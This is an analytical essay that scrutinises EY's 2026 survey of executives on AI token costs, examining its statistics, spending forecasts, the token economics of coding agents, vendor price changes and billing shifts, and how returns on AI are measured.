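The 98% looks like the best evidence of a pivot, but any rethink counts towards it, including a decision to expand. The length of the list matters too. Between them, EY's release, the Polish version on infoWire.pl and TechInformed's report give shares for eight things that token costs led organizations to reconsider, from vendors' pricing to the pace of the rollout. Only one of the eight, the scope of the rollout, drew more than half of the respondents. If a respondent's answer on each item had nothing to do with the others, the share choosing none of the eight would be the product of the shares that passed over each one:

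0.63 × 0.63 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.68 × 0.70 × 0.48 × 0.56 ≈ 0.02

The other 98% would choose at least one. Real answers are not independent, so the exact match is partly luck. But a long list can produce a figure near 100% even when most people skip most of the items.

In EY's favor, a question that asks respondents directly about change doesn't require an earlier survey for comparison. But "reconsider" is a weak test of change, because a single budget meeting would count as reconsidering.

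Other surveys of AI costs have the same problem. Kelly (2026), in *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*, reported that 89% of organizations in research by the software company Cloudera had scaled back or had to redesign their AI plans because of token costs. The headline attributed the whole 89% to scaling back, although a company that moved every project to a cheaper model would count as redesigning. KPMG's worldwide survey for the second quarter was more specific. According to Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026), nearly half of the leaders said they had already scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits.

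| Survey | What the leader reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, United States | Token costs led the organization to reconsider its approach | 98% |
| Cloudera | Token costs led it to scale back or redesign AI plans | 89% |
| KPMG, worldwide | It scaled back AI agents because costs outweighed benefits | Nearly 50% |
| EY, United States | Token costs led it to reconsider the scope of its rollout by reducing it | 15% |

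KPMG's figure is more than three times EY's 15%, but both could be right. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) describes a sample of more than 2,000 leaders in 20 countries, so the populations differ, and the questions differ even more. A bank that shut down one expensive agent and started five others would have scaled back an agent but hardly reduced the scope of its rollout. KPMG's question is better for finding out whether companies drop unprofitable AI projects, and EY's is better for finding out whether they are retreating from AI overall. Neither survey supports a figure near 100% for a change of direction.

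### The missing baseline

EY's published results from the first four waves contain no question about tokens. The closest question is from autumn 2024, when 69% of leaders told EY they were concerned about the cost implications of increased AI use. (A chart in EY's fuller report, *AI survey shows investment boosts ROI, but leaders continue to see risks*, gives 70%.) Because the questions differ, the 13-point difference between that 69% and the 82% of 2026 doesn't necessarily show a rise in concern.

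The two questions are too different to show a change. EY reported the 2024 answers in a section on energy, next to concerns about emissions targets and the reliability of the power supply, so many respondents may have been thinking of electricity. EY also reported the 69% for senior leaders in general and the 82% only for those at organizations investing in AI. The 13-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but different wording could easily explain it. The older figure does show that most leaders already said they were worried about the cost of AI a year and a half before the fifth wave.

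Doubts about value are not new either. In the same autumn 2024 wave, EY found that half of the leaders saw enthusiasm for AI declining across their companies. EY's spring 2025 report, *Why agentic AI is a revolution stuck in an evolution*, was subtitled "Why isn't rising AI spend translating into enterprise-scale gains?" In July 2026, EY presented a similar question as a new preoccupation.

EY has also found a turning point in every wave. In spring 2024 one of its executives said AI was moving out of the hype phase, and that autumn EY wrote that the nature of AI investments was changing. In 2025 it reported a "strategic shift" towards custom tools in the spring and an "inflection point" towards growth in the autumn. Some of these shifts may have been real, but a firm that publishes a survey twice a year has a reason to look for news in each one, so the claim of a fifth shift needs more support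 than a headline.

KPMG surveyed large US companies in almost the same weeks, and its survey does allow a comparison with the previous quarter. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that planned investment was about level, as was the share of companies deploying agents, at 53%, down from 55%. The share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled, from 9% to 18%. The survey also found that 41% of leaders would consider "token-maxxing", while only 22% opposed it. So much openness to rewarding sheer volume would be odd if large companies had already turned from adoption to value by May.

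EY could easily fill the gap in its data by repeating the token questions word for word in a sixth wave. That would give the first real comparison, especially on the 15% who were reducing scope. EY released both earlier autumn waves in the second week of December.

### Spending against forecasts

EY can compare AI spending from year to year. In several waves of the survey, it has published the share of leaders whose organizations spend $10 million or more on AI and the share who expected to reach that level the next year. All the percentages include only leaders at organizations investing in AI.

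| Survey | At $10 million or more | Expected to be there a year later | Actual share a year later | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 16% | 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| Autumn 2024 | 19% | 34% | About 26% (estimate) | About 8 points |
| Spring 2025 | 21% | 35% | 23% | 12 points |
| Autumn 2025 | About 26% (estimate) | Not published | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | 23% | Not published | – | – |

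The autumn 2025 estimate comes from other figures in EY's release for that wave. Among all leaders at organizations investing in AI, 57% reported significant productivity gains. The figure was 71% at organizations spending $10 million or more and 52% at those spending less. These two figures average to 57% only if about 26% of the organizations spent $10 million or more. Because EY rounds its percentages, the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 32%, so the estimate is as consistent with no change as with a slow rise.

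In spring 2024 and again in spring 2025, leaders expected the share to rise by 14 points in a year. It rose by 5 points and then by 2. Alarm about token costs probably did not cause the first shortfall. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, wrote in June 2026 that only months earlier chief executives had been pushing employees to use AI as much as possible. EY describes the second shortfall as "a disconnect between early hype and current fiscal reality" in a release about token costs, which suggests a connection, but companies had already fallen short of their forecasts by April 2025.

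A simpler explanation is that executives overestimate how quickly their organizations will spend. EY (2024) accepted the first forecast and announced that the number of companies at $10 million was "set to nearly double". When that didn't happen, EY's 2025 release compared the new 21% with the previous year's 16% and left out the 30% forecast. EY first compared a spending forecast with its outcome in July 2026, which made a pattern at least a year old seem new.

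The share is also a crude measure, because it would not change if a company raised its spending from $1 million to $9 million, or from $11 million to $100 million. Total spending could therefore have grown a great deal while the share barely moved, and the growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that it did.

Ambiguities in EY's wording could make the second shortfall look larger than it was. In 2025 EY wrote of organizations that "have currently invested" $10 million or more, which could mean their total spending to date. In 2026 it wrote of organizations "spending at that level today", which sounds like an annual rate. Also, a leader who said in April 2025 what the organization would spend "next year" may have meant the calendar year 2026, which was only a third over when the fifth wave began.

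### Half of which budget?

EY's most striking contrast is in budgets. It says that 18% of leaders planned a year earlier to commit half or more of their "total budget" to AI by now, but only 3% have done so. Outsiders cannot check the 18% figure because it appears in neither the release nor the full report for spring 2025.

EY is also unclear about which budget it means. It referred to total budgets in 2024 and July 2026, but to IT budgets in December 2025, when it reported that 3% of leaders' organizations gave AI half or more of their IT budgets and that 19% expected to do so the next year. EY says it has kept its tracking questions unchanged, so if the budget question is one of them, at least one of these descriptions is imprecise.

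For a retailer with total costs of $1 billion and an IT budget of $30 million, "half the budget" could mean $500 million or $15 million, depending on whether it refers to total costs or IT spending.

Judging by EY's own numbers, many respondents were probably thinking of their IT budgets, or perhaps their departments' budgets, rather than the whole organization's. In spring 2024, half of the leaders planned to give AI at least 25% of their total budgets in the coming year, but only 30% expected to spend $10 million or more. So at least 20% expected to give AI a quarter or more of the budget and still spend less than $10 million, which is possible only if the budget is under $40 million. That is small for an organization with senior vice presidents, but ordinary for an IT budget.

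The actual share was 3% in both waves for which EY has published it, autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The 18% figure was a planned share, so whichever budget respondents had in mind, the share did not fall from 18% to 3%.

### How large a change EY could detect

EY gives a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points. The standard formula for a 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

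where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people who answered. For a share of 50% among 534 people, the margin is 4.2 points. It shrinks as the share moves away from 50%, so for the 23% spending $10 million or more it is about 3.6.

Comparing two waves takes a larger margin because both figures are uncertain. The formula becomes

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

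The share rose from 21% of 500 people in one wave to 23% of 534 in the next, a difference of 2 points, or roughly eleven respondents in the second wave. The margin of error on that change is about 5 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 7.

| Comparison | Difference | Needed for detection | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share, spring 2024 to spring 2025 | 5 points | 4.8 points | Borderline |
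| Actual share, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 2 points | 5.1 points | No |
| Actual share, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | 7 points | 4.8 points | Yes |
| Spring 2024 forecast against outcome | 9 points | 5.4 points | Yes |
| Spring 2025 forecast against outcome | 12 points | 5.5 points | Yes |

These thresholds are slightly too low because they are based on the full samples, and about 5% of respondents in the early waves worked for organizations that weren't investing in AI. Whether the first comparison meets its threshold could depend on that correction and on rounding.

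The share of big spenders grew over two years, and the forecasts were too high in both. The survey shows no sign of a fall in the last year, though EY's samples are too small to rule out a modest one. They are also too small to show that the forecasts got worse. The forecasts missed by 9 and 12 points, and that 3-point difference would have to be at least 8 points to be distinguished from sampling error.

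### What the formula assumes

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from selecting people at random, so it applies only to random samples. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) explains that a probability sample selects people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as all the telephone numbers in the country. The formula for the margin of error works because each person had a known chance of selection.

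Nobody keeps a complete list of American senior vice presidents from which to draw a random sample. EY discloses that a vendor ran the survey online but not how the vendor found its respondents. Vendors often use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small payment. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, points out that these panels are not drawn from a list of the population, and that people who would never join one have no chance of selection. Surveying 5,000 panel members would lower the formula's margin of error to 1.4 points, but if executives who take online surveys are keener on AI than those who don't, the result would be just as far off.

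Pollsters disagree about whether to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. AAPOR (2016) lists the random-sample formula among four common ways to estimate precision for nonprobability samples, so EY's practice is not unusual. But in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to AAPOR's national conference, Langer (2026) quoted an earlier AAPOR report that called such a margin "misleading". AAPOR's code also requires anyone who publishes one to describe the model behind it in detail, and EY's methodology note contains no such description.

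Langer worries more about who or what is answering surveys. He described a US criminal case in which survey executives allegedly recruited people to pose as genuine respondents and billed $10 million for the data. He also cited a 2026 study of several panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to nearly 20% of cases, and in 41% on one panel. Even honestly run panels give people a reason to say yes to an opening question, because the right answer gets them into a paid survey.

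None of this is evidence against EY's vendor. But a survey of senior executives is an obvious target for people who lie to qualify, since anyone can tick "senior vice president", and they may then agree with whatever they are asked. That would inflate the high agreement figures that fill the July release. Apart from the 98%, EY reports that 95% expect their relationship with software vendors to change, 94% say AI speeds up software development and 93% want a governance framework. Real executives could also agree with everything, but such uniform agreement makes the separate percentages less informative.

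### The groups whose size EY has not published

EY reports only the survey's overall margin of error, as polling organizations often do, according to Pew Research Center. But its main token results come from smaller groups of respondents, and EY has not published the sizes of those groups, as TechInformed pointed out. For a result of 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points in a group of 250 and 10 points in a group of 100.

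The group's exact size hardly matters for one important result. The gap between the 37% reconsidering scope by expanding it and the 15% reconsidering it by reducing it would exceed sampling error in a group of only about 40 people. The gap between the 29% speeding up and the 15% slowing down would need a little over 80. The group was very probably larger than that, so sampling error is unlikely to explain EY's finding that more organizations are accelerating than braking. This is the best-supported of EY's token findings, and it fits poorly with the idea of a retreat.

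The more serious problem is which respondents counted as users of token-based tools. Every language model consumes tokens, but an executive whose company pays a flat fee per seat may never have seen a token count and may have answered that the company does not use such tools. Those who answered yes are more likely to have seen a metered bill. If so, the 98% describes people who already had a reason to think about token costs, and the figure would be lower among AI-using companies in general.

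### What repetition can rescue

EY has a reasonable answer to many of these objections, because it has used the same definition of its audience and the same tracking questions since 2024. If the panel attracts AI enthusiasts, it presumably attracted them in every wave, and a constant bias cancels out when waves are compared. Surveying senior people is also a strength, because a senior vice president is far more likely than an ordinary employee to know whether the company is widening its use of AI, even if only the finance department knows what it spends.

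That makes the spending series useful, but comparisons between waves have limits. EY does not say that it followed the same people or organizations, so some of the movement comes from a change of respondents. It also does not say how it divided the fifth wave's respondents between industries, though it did for earlier waves. The mix of ranks also affects the results. In autumn 2024, 88% of senior and executive vice presidents said a stronger data infrastructure would speed up AI adoption, compared with 78% of C-suite officers. The vice presidents were also more likely to say they sometimes felt they were failing as leaders on AI, by 61% to 47%. With such gaps, a few more vice presidents in one wave could move a result by a point or two, which is as much as the spending share moved in the last year.

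And the defense doesn't reach the headline, because EY has published the token questions for only one wave.

That wave's answers were also ten weeks old when EY published them, and much of the public alarm came during those weeks. Uber's spending cap became public on 2 June, and Landymore's article about chief executives reversing course appeared on 15 June. Companies may have pulled back further by late July than they told EY in the spring. But CIO Dive reported in the week of the release that OpenAI had cut the price of two models, Luna and Terra.

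## Why do token bills rise while AI gets cheaper?

On 30 July 2026, two days after EY published its survey, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by 80%. That is compatible with the worry about costs that EY's respondents had reported, because a token bill is the product of three numbers, a shorter version of Uber's six:

token bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

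Suppose that over a year a company gives AI three times as many tasks, each task uses ten times as many tokens because an agent now does the work, and the average price per token falls by 80%. The bill is then 3 × 10 × 0.2 = 6 times as high as before, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise an 80% price cut.

Of the three factors, the number of tasks is the hardest to find figures for. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the number of people using Claude Code each week doubled between January and February. At Uber, weekly requests to agents grew more than ninefold between February and August. Neither figure counts tasks, but both suggest that much of the rise in bills comes from staff using AI more, as their companies told them to.

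Lower prices also create new tasks by making smaller jobs worth doing. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the president of Replit, which makes a coding tool, says Luna has opened up uses that his company had not expected to build for a long time. This testimonial appears in a sales announcement, so it is weak evidence of how much use will grow. After an 80% price cut, a customer's spending rises only if it uses more than five times as many tokens.

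### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Once an agent has opened a file, its software resends the instructions, the file and the record of every earlier step, along with anything new, each time the model chooses the next step.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each round adds 2,000 tokens, made up of the model's answer and the output of whatever tool it called. Over n rounds, the total input is

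input tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Fifty rounds use 2.95 million input tokens, but only 108,000 of them are new, so the model processes each token 27 times on average. The number of tokens reprocessed from earlier rounds grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds use 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as fifty.

| | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
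| Input tokens sent | 2.95 million | 10.9 million |
| Of which new | 108,000 | 208,000 |
| Input cost at $5 per million, no caching | $14.75 | $54.50 |
| Input cost with repeated tokens at a tenth of the price | $1.96 | $6.39 |

Prompt caching cuts the cost of the fifty rounds by 87%, but even with caching, doubling the number of rounds more than triples the cost.

Caching terms matter more for agents than for chat. For its GPT-6 models, OpenAI charges 25% extra for writing new text to the cache, which would bring the $1.96 to about $2.10. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the standard cache retention as 30 minutes, with 12 hours available at twice the price. If an agent waits longer than the retention period for someone to approve its next step, OpenAI may charge full price for its whole history when work resumes. OpenAI also charges double for all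 of the input in any GPT-6.2 Astra request that exceeds 272,000 input tokens. The agent in the example would pass that threshold in its 133rd round.

A model with a higher input price can cost less to use if it charges less for repeated input. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens but only $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the full price. The same fifty rounds would cost $1.43 for input, before any charge for writing to the cache, compared with $1.96 for a model with an input price of $5 and the usual discount. A buyer who compared only the headline input prices would choose the more expensive model, at least for jobs where the model writes little.

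### What agents used on 500 real bugs

Real agents are less regular than this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software. Each task comes with tests that show whether a fix works. All the models ran in the same agent software and tried every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

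The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a model about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding question the model answers in a single response. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. Bai and colleagues looked more closely at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that tokens read from the cache were the largest expense in every phase of the work. These are the cheapest kind of token, but there were so many that they cost more than everything the model wrote.

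The figure of 1,200 is a ratio of tokens, and the gap in dollars is narrower because so many of an agent's tokens come from the cache at a discount. The jobs also differ, since the agent fixes the bug while a chat about it leaves the repair to a person. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with EY's customer-service example, in which the cost per question rose thirtyfold.

The cost of running the same model on the same task often differed considerably between runs. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Tasks that were expensive on average also varied the most in cost.

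The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the costlier runs, agents more often reopened files and edited the same file again. Agents also used more tokens on tasks they failed. An agent that can't detect when a task is beyond its ability keeps trying, and the customer pays for those attempts. On the 100 tasks that no model solved, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 2 million more tokens per task than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the difference was under half a million.

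These costs are hard to predict. Professional developers' estimates of how long each task would take a person were only loosely related to token use. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues also had each model inspect the code and forecast how many tokens the repair would use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was never higher than 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship, and the forecasts were consistently too low. For two of the older models, making the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

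All eight models date from 2025. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November 2026 models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The exact multiples in the study are therefore probably out of date, but the reason for them still applies, since newer agents also send their history back to the model at every round.

### Whether better instructions help

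*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested whether a careful task description makes an agent's cost lower and steadier. The tests, run in August, used Kimi K3, a newer model from the same family as Kimi-K2. Smékal took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote each up in twelve ways, from a complete specification to a bare "user story" describing what someone wants from the software. He ran every version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

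Cutting the full specification down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% depending on the task. Most of the other sections had little effect. Removing the assumptions or the list of edge cases, for instance, made runs slightly cheaper. At low effort, the cheapest realistic prompt on four of the five tasks was the raw output of the failing test. A concrete statement of what has to work seems to lower the cost, however long the document around it is.

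The effort setting affected cost much more than the wording did. The average run cost about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum. On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs overall, so the extra reasoning could hardly have improved the results there. It might improve results on harder tasks.

None of the descriptions made the cost steadier. Repeated runs of an identical prompt had a typical spread of 1.34, meaning about two-thirds of them cost between 75% and 134% of the median. This is consistent with the twofold gap in Bai and colleagues' data. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, the most expensive of four runs will cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

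The studies differ on which tokens made up the largest share of the cost. In Smékal's runs, output was under 3% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, whereas cached input was the biggest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5. He attributes such splits to each vendor's prices and to how much of the input comes from the cache, so a company can't assume one vendor's pattern holds for another.

Smékal also found that a trial run forecasts a task's cost better than asking the model. In a small test of five tasks on one model, one trial run of a new task, costing 11 cents, predicted its cost under other descriptions and effort settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget would still have to be 1.9 times the prediction to be sufficient in nine cases out of ten. Because the method requires doing the task once, it suits jobs that a company repeats better than one-off repairs.

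### Unpredictable tasks, predictable months

EY's argument for new executives and controls depends on agents' costs being hard to forecast. These experiments support that for a single task. A company pays for thousands of tasks, though, and much of the variation averages out:

relative spread of the total = relative spread of one task ÷ √(number of tasks)

Suppose the standard deviation of one task's cost is as large as the average cost. The monthly total then has a relative spread of 20% with 25 tasks and 1% with 10,000. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that the average cost stays the same, but the second assumption fails in practice. The average changes when staff move from asking questions to assigning repairs, someone turns up the effort setting, or a new model works for longer before it stops. Running more tasks doesn't cancel out these changes.

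So growth in the number and size of tasks can explain why a large company uses up a year's budget by spring, but random variation between runs can't. That growth is easier to manage than EY suggests, because a company that measures both every week can revise its forecast.

### Cheaper tokens, and dearer ones

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three tiers, with Luna the cheapest, Terra in the middle and Sol the most capable. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Sol's price cut followed on 21 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists reductions of 20% for input and a third for output, lasting at least until 21 November. In September OpenAI introduced GPT-6, with a more expensive top tier, Astra.

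| Model | List price from | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July launch | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July launch | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10.00 | $50.00 |
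| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8.00 | $40.00 |

The price of OpenAI's cheapest tier fell by at least 90% in under three months, but the price of its best model rose. A company paid $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 at the time of EY's survey, and $8 and $40 for OpenAI's strongest general model in November. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted when version 5.1 of Fable came out that Anthropic had kept the model's price level from June until November. Anthropic then cut it by a fifth.

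OpenAI attributes the July cuts to efficiency. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite some of the low-level code that runs the model, which cut serving costs by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains are separate, together they lower costs by about 30%, far short of 80%. The rest must have come from improvements that OpenAI didn't quantify or from a smaller profit margin. Competition is a likely reason for a smaller margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

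The price cut made switching attractive. Willison (2026) noted the same day that Luna's input price, which had matched that of Anthropic's cheapest model, was now a fifth of it. He moved one of his demonstration sites from a Google model to Luna.

Models with the same price per token can differ widely in cost per task. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had identical list prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, found that the two tied on its general index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. They also tied on its index of coding agents, where Astra cost about 60% as much, a saving the firm attributed to Astra's low token use. Two companies that bought equally good models at the same price per token could therefore have had bills that differed by more than a factor of two.

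### When the flat fee ends

A company's bill can also rise even if it uses no more AI than before, because its vendor switches from a flat fee to charging by usage. Two of the best-known coding products made that switch in the months around EY's survey.

GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, moved its assistant Copilot to usage-based billing on 1 June. Copilot had previously counted "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same. Each plan now includes a monthly credit that users spend on tokens at list prices. GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it) and could no longer do so. This is better evidence for a subsidy than anything in EY's paper. But the subsidy GitHub describes was in the flat fee, and it ended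 when GitHub began charging by use, shortly before token prices fell.

GitHub did not change its seat prices. A seat on the Business plan costs $19 a month and includes $19 of credit, which colleagues can share. Existing customers received $30 of credit per seat for June, July and August. Suppose 90 programmers at a company with 100 seats use $5 of tokens each, and the other ten run agents and use $200 each. Together they use $2,450.

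| | Shared credit | Use beyond the credit | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August | $3,000 | None | $1,900 |
| From September | $1,900 | $550 | $2,450 |

The bill rises by 29% in September although nobody has changed how they work. Light users save nothing because the seat fee is the minimum charge, but their unused credit lowers the cost of their colleagues' agents. If credits weren't shared, the ten heavy users would run $1,810 over their own credits and the bill would be $3,710. An administrator can block spending beyond the credit, which keeps the bill at $1,900 but stops the agents before the end of the month.

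Anthropic introduced usage-based pricing for its Enterprise plan in November 2025, according to a company spokesperson. Later reports treated the change as new. Tarre (2026) reported it as news on 18 April in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* puts the announcement in May 2026. Gizmodo also first reported the change as new in April, but corrected its article after the spokesperson's statement and then found the new terms in a copy of Anthropic's support page archived in January. Existing customers move to the new pricing only at renewal, so many first noticed the change in the spring, and some may not have moved yet.

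The reports also give different seat fees, probably because they describe different stages. Tarre and Forrester list two kinds of seat, at $10 and $20 a month. According to the spokesperson, Anthropic replaced these in February with a single $20 seat.

Under the older contracts, a Premium seat cost $200 a month and a Standard seat $40, and both included a usage allowance. A company that replaces a Premium seat with the new one saves money if the employee uses less than $180 of tokens a month.

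| Employee's monthly tokens at list price | Old Premium seat | New seat plus tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | $40 |
| $180 | $200 | $200 |
| $580 | $200 | $600 |
| $2,000 | $200 | $2,020 |

The last two rows assume that the old allowance would have covered that much use, but it may not have for the heaviest users. The third row matches an estimate by Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm helps companies negotiate software contracts. He told The Information that costs could triple for some customers. Judging by Uber's bills from the spring, a typical engineer would have cost about the same under either contract, while the heaviest users would have cost up to ten times as much under the new one.

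The break-even point for a Standard seat is only $20 of tokens, so many ordinary users may cost more too. The companies that benefit most are those that had bought Premium seats for people who rarely used them.

Other terms reduce what the winners gain. Forrester says customers used to get 10% to 15% off Anthropic's list prices, and a company that loses a 15% discount pays almost 18% more for the same tokens. Tarre reports that new contracts require a monthly spending commitment, which Anthropic sets from its own estimate of the customer's use. If the estimate is too high, a light user may get none of the saving. Anthropic also charges 10% more for its newer models if customers want all processing done in the United States.

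Forrester attributes the shift to scripts and agents, which consume far more than a person at a keyboard can. Flat fees are profitable for the vendor only if most users consume a small part of what they have bought. Forrester sees OpenAI and Google moving in the same direction. The change also helps explain EY's finding on concern, because some of the leaders EY surveyed in April and May were probably seeing itemized token costs for the first time, after years in which vendors bore the risk of heavy use.

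### Does the burden last?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the high cost of running AI models will persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his case and replies to it. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers must pay for them to get the benefit. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay to run the model for every task.

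Ord also thinks training is a poor substitute for running a model longer. He draws on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power to answer with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised its score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. At that rate, matching the first gain through training would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computing power.

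Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000 figure, because Ord based it on slopes he read off a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and training methods have improved since. Its main objection is that although new, difficult abilities are expensive when they first appear, the cost of reaching any given level of ability then falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. It falls because developers train small models to imitate large ones, find faster ways to run them, teach them to reason in fewer words and buy better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

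A job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at Epoch AI's faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower rate. OpenAI reports an even steeper decline. It says Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall, though OpenAI chose the comparison. Epoch AI qualifies its own estimate, noting that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, tend to be more brittle, and may not work well as agents below a certain size.

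*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why Ord and Epoch AI can both point to evidence. The researchers combined token prices from April 2024 onward with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to calculate the price of each test run. A model's low token price could therefore be offset by using more tokens. They then compared models with similar scores and kept only those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For a fixed score on hard science questions or competition mathematics, the price of a run fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

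Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each benchmark on the models of the day, regardless of score, stayed level or rose. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which used up everything that cheaper computing had saved.

A company's choice of model therefore determines which trend its bill follows. If its agent already sorts customer complaints well enough, it can move the job to a cheaper model each year. If prices fall fivefold a year, it would have to sort five times as many complaints each year to spend the same amount. If it gives every job to the best model available, it gets better work but may never see the price fall. EY's advice to attempt new and more ambitious things pushes companies towards using the best models.

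The evidence is weakest for programming, where much of the spending on agents goes. For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points, and their estimate is consistent with no fall in price. Prices in late 2026 are more encouraging, even for customers who want the best model. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than its predecessor and scored 49% on FrontierCode, a difficult coding test, up from its predecessor's 32%. Anthropic didn't publish how many tokens the models used to get those scores, so the cost per solved problem may have changed by more or less than the price per token.

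EY warned that prices might rise once vendors stopped subsidizing them. For companies paying by the token, prices instead fell in the months after the survey. A company that moved its spring workload unchanged from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Sol would pay 60% less for input and two-thirds less for output, provided the newer model used no more tokens. A company that moved to Astra would pay more per token, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on the value of the better work.

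## Does the spending pay?

In EY's July 2026 survey, 98% of leaders whose organizations were investing in AI said they had seen a positive return on investment. But when other researchers asked whether AI had changed a company's profits, costs or sales, most respondents reported no change. Both results can be right, because a company can earn a small positive return on AI without a noticeable change in its accounts.

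### A question that almost everyone answers yes

The return on an investment is

ROI = (gain − cost) ÷ cost

A company that spends $1 million on AI and gains $1.01 million has a 1% return, and one that gains $3 million on the same spending has a 200% return, but both count equally towards the 98%. In its full report on the autumn 2024 survey wave, EY labels the measure "Any positive ROI". TechInformed noted that the published 2026 results include no average return.

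The share of companies reporting a positive return was already 97% in EY's *Artificial intelligence investments set to remain strong in 2025* (2024), and EY reported 97% again in spring 2025. The rise to 98% is within the sampling error of about two points. Because the share counts any positive return, it would stay the same if every company's return fell by half, so it can't show whether higher token bills have reduced returns.

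Results for particular areas of business have more room to change. Between spring and autumn 2024, the share of leaders reporting a positive return rose from 77% to 84% for operational efficiency and from 69% to 75% for product innovation. EY's July 2026 release covers only two areas and reports "significant" returns instead of positive ones, so its figures can't extend the earlier series.

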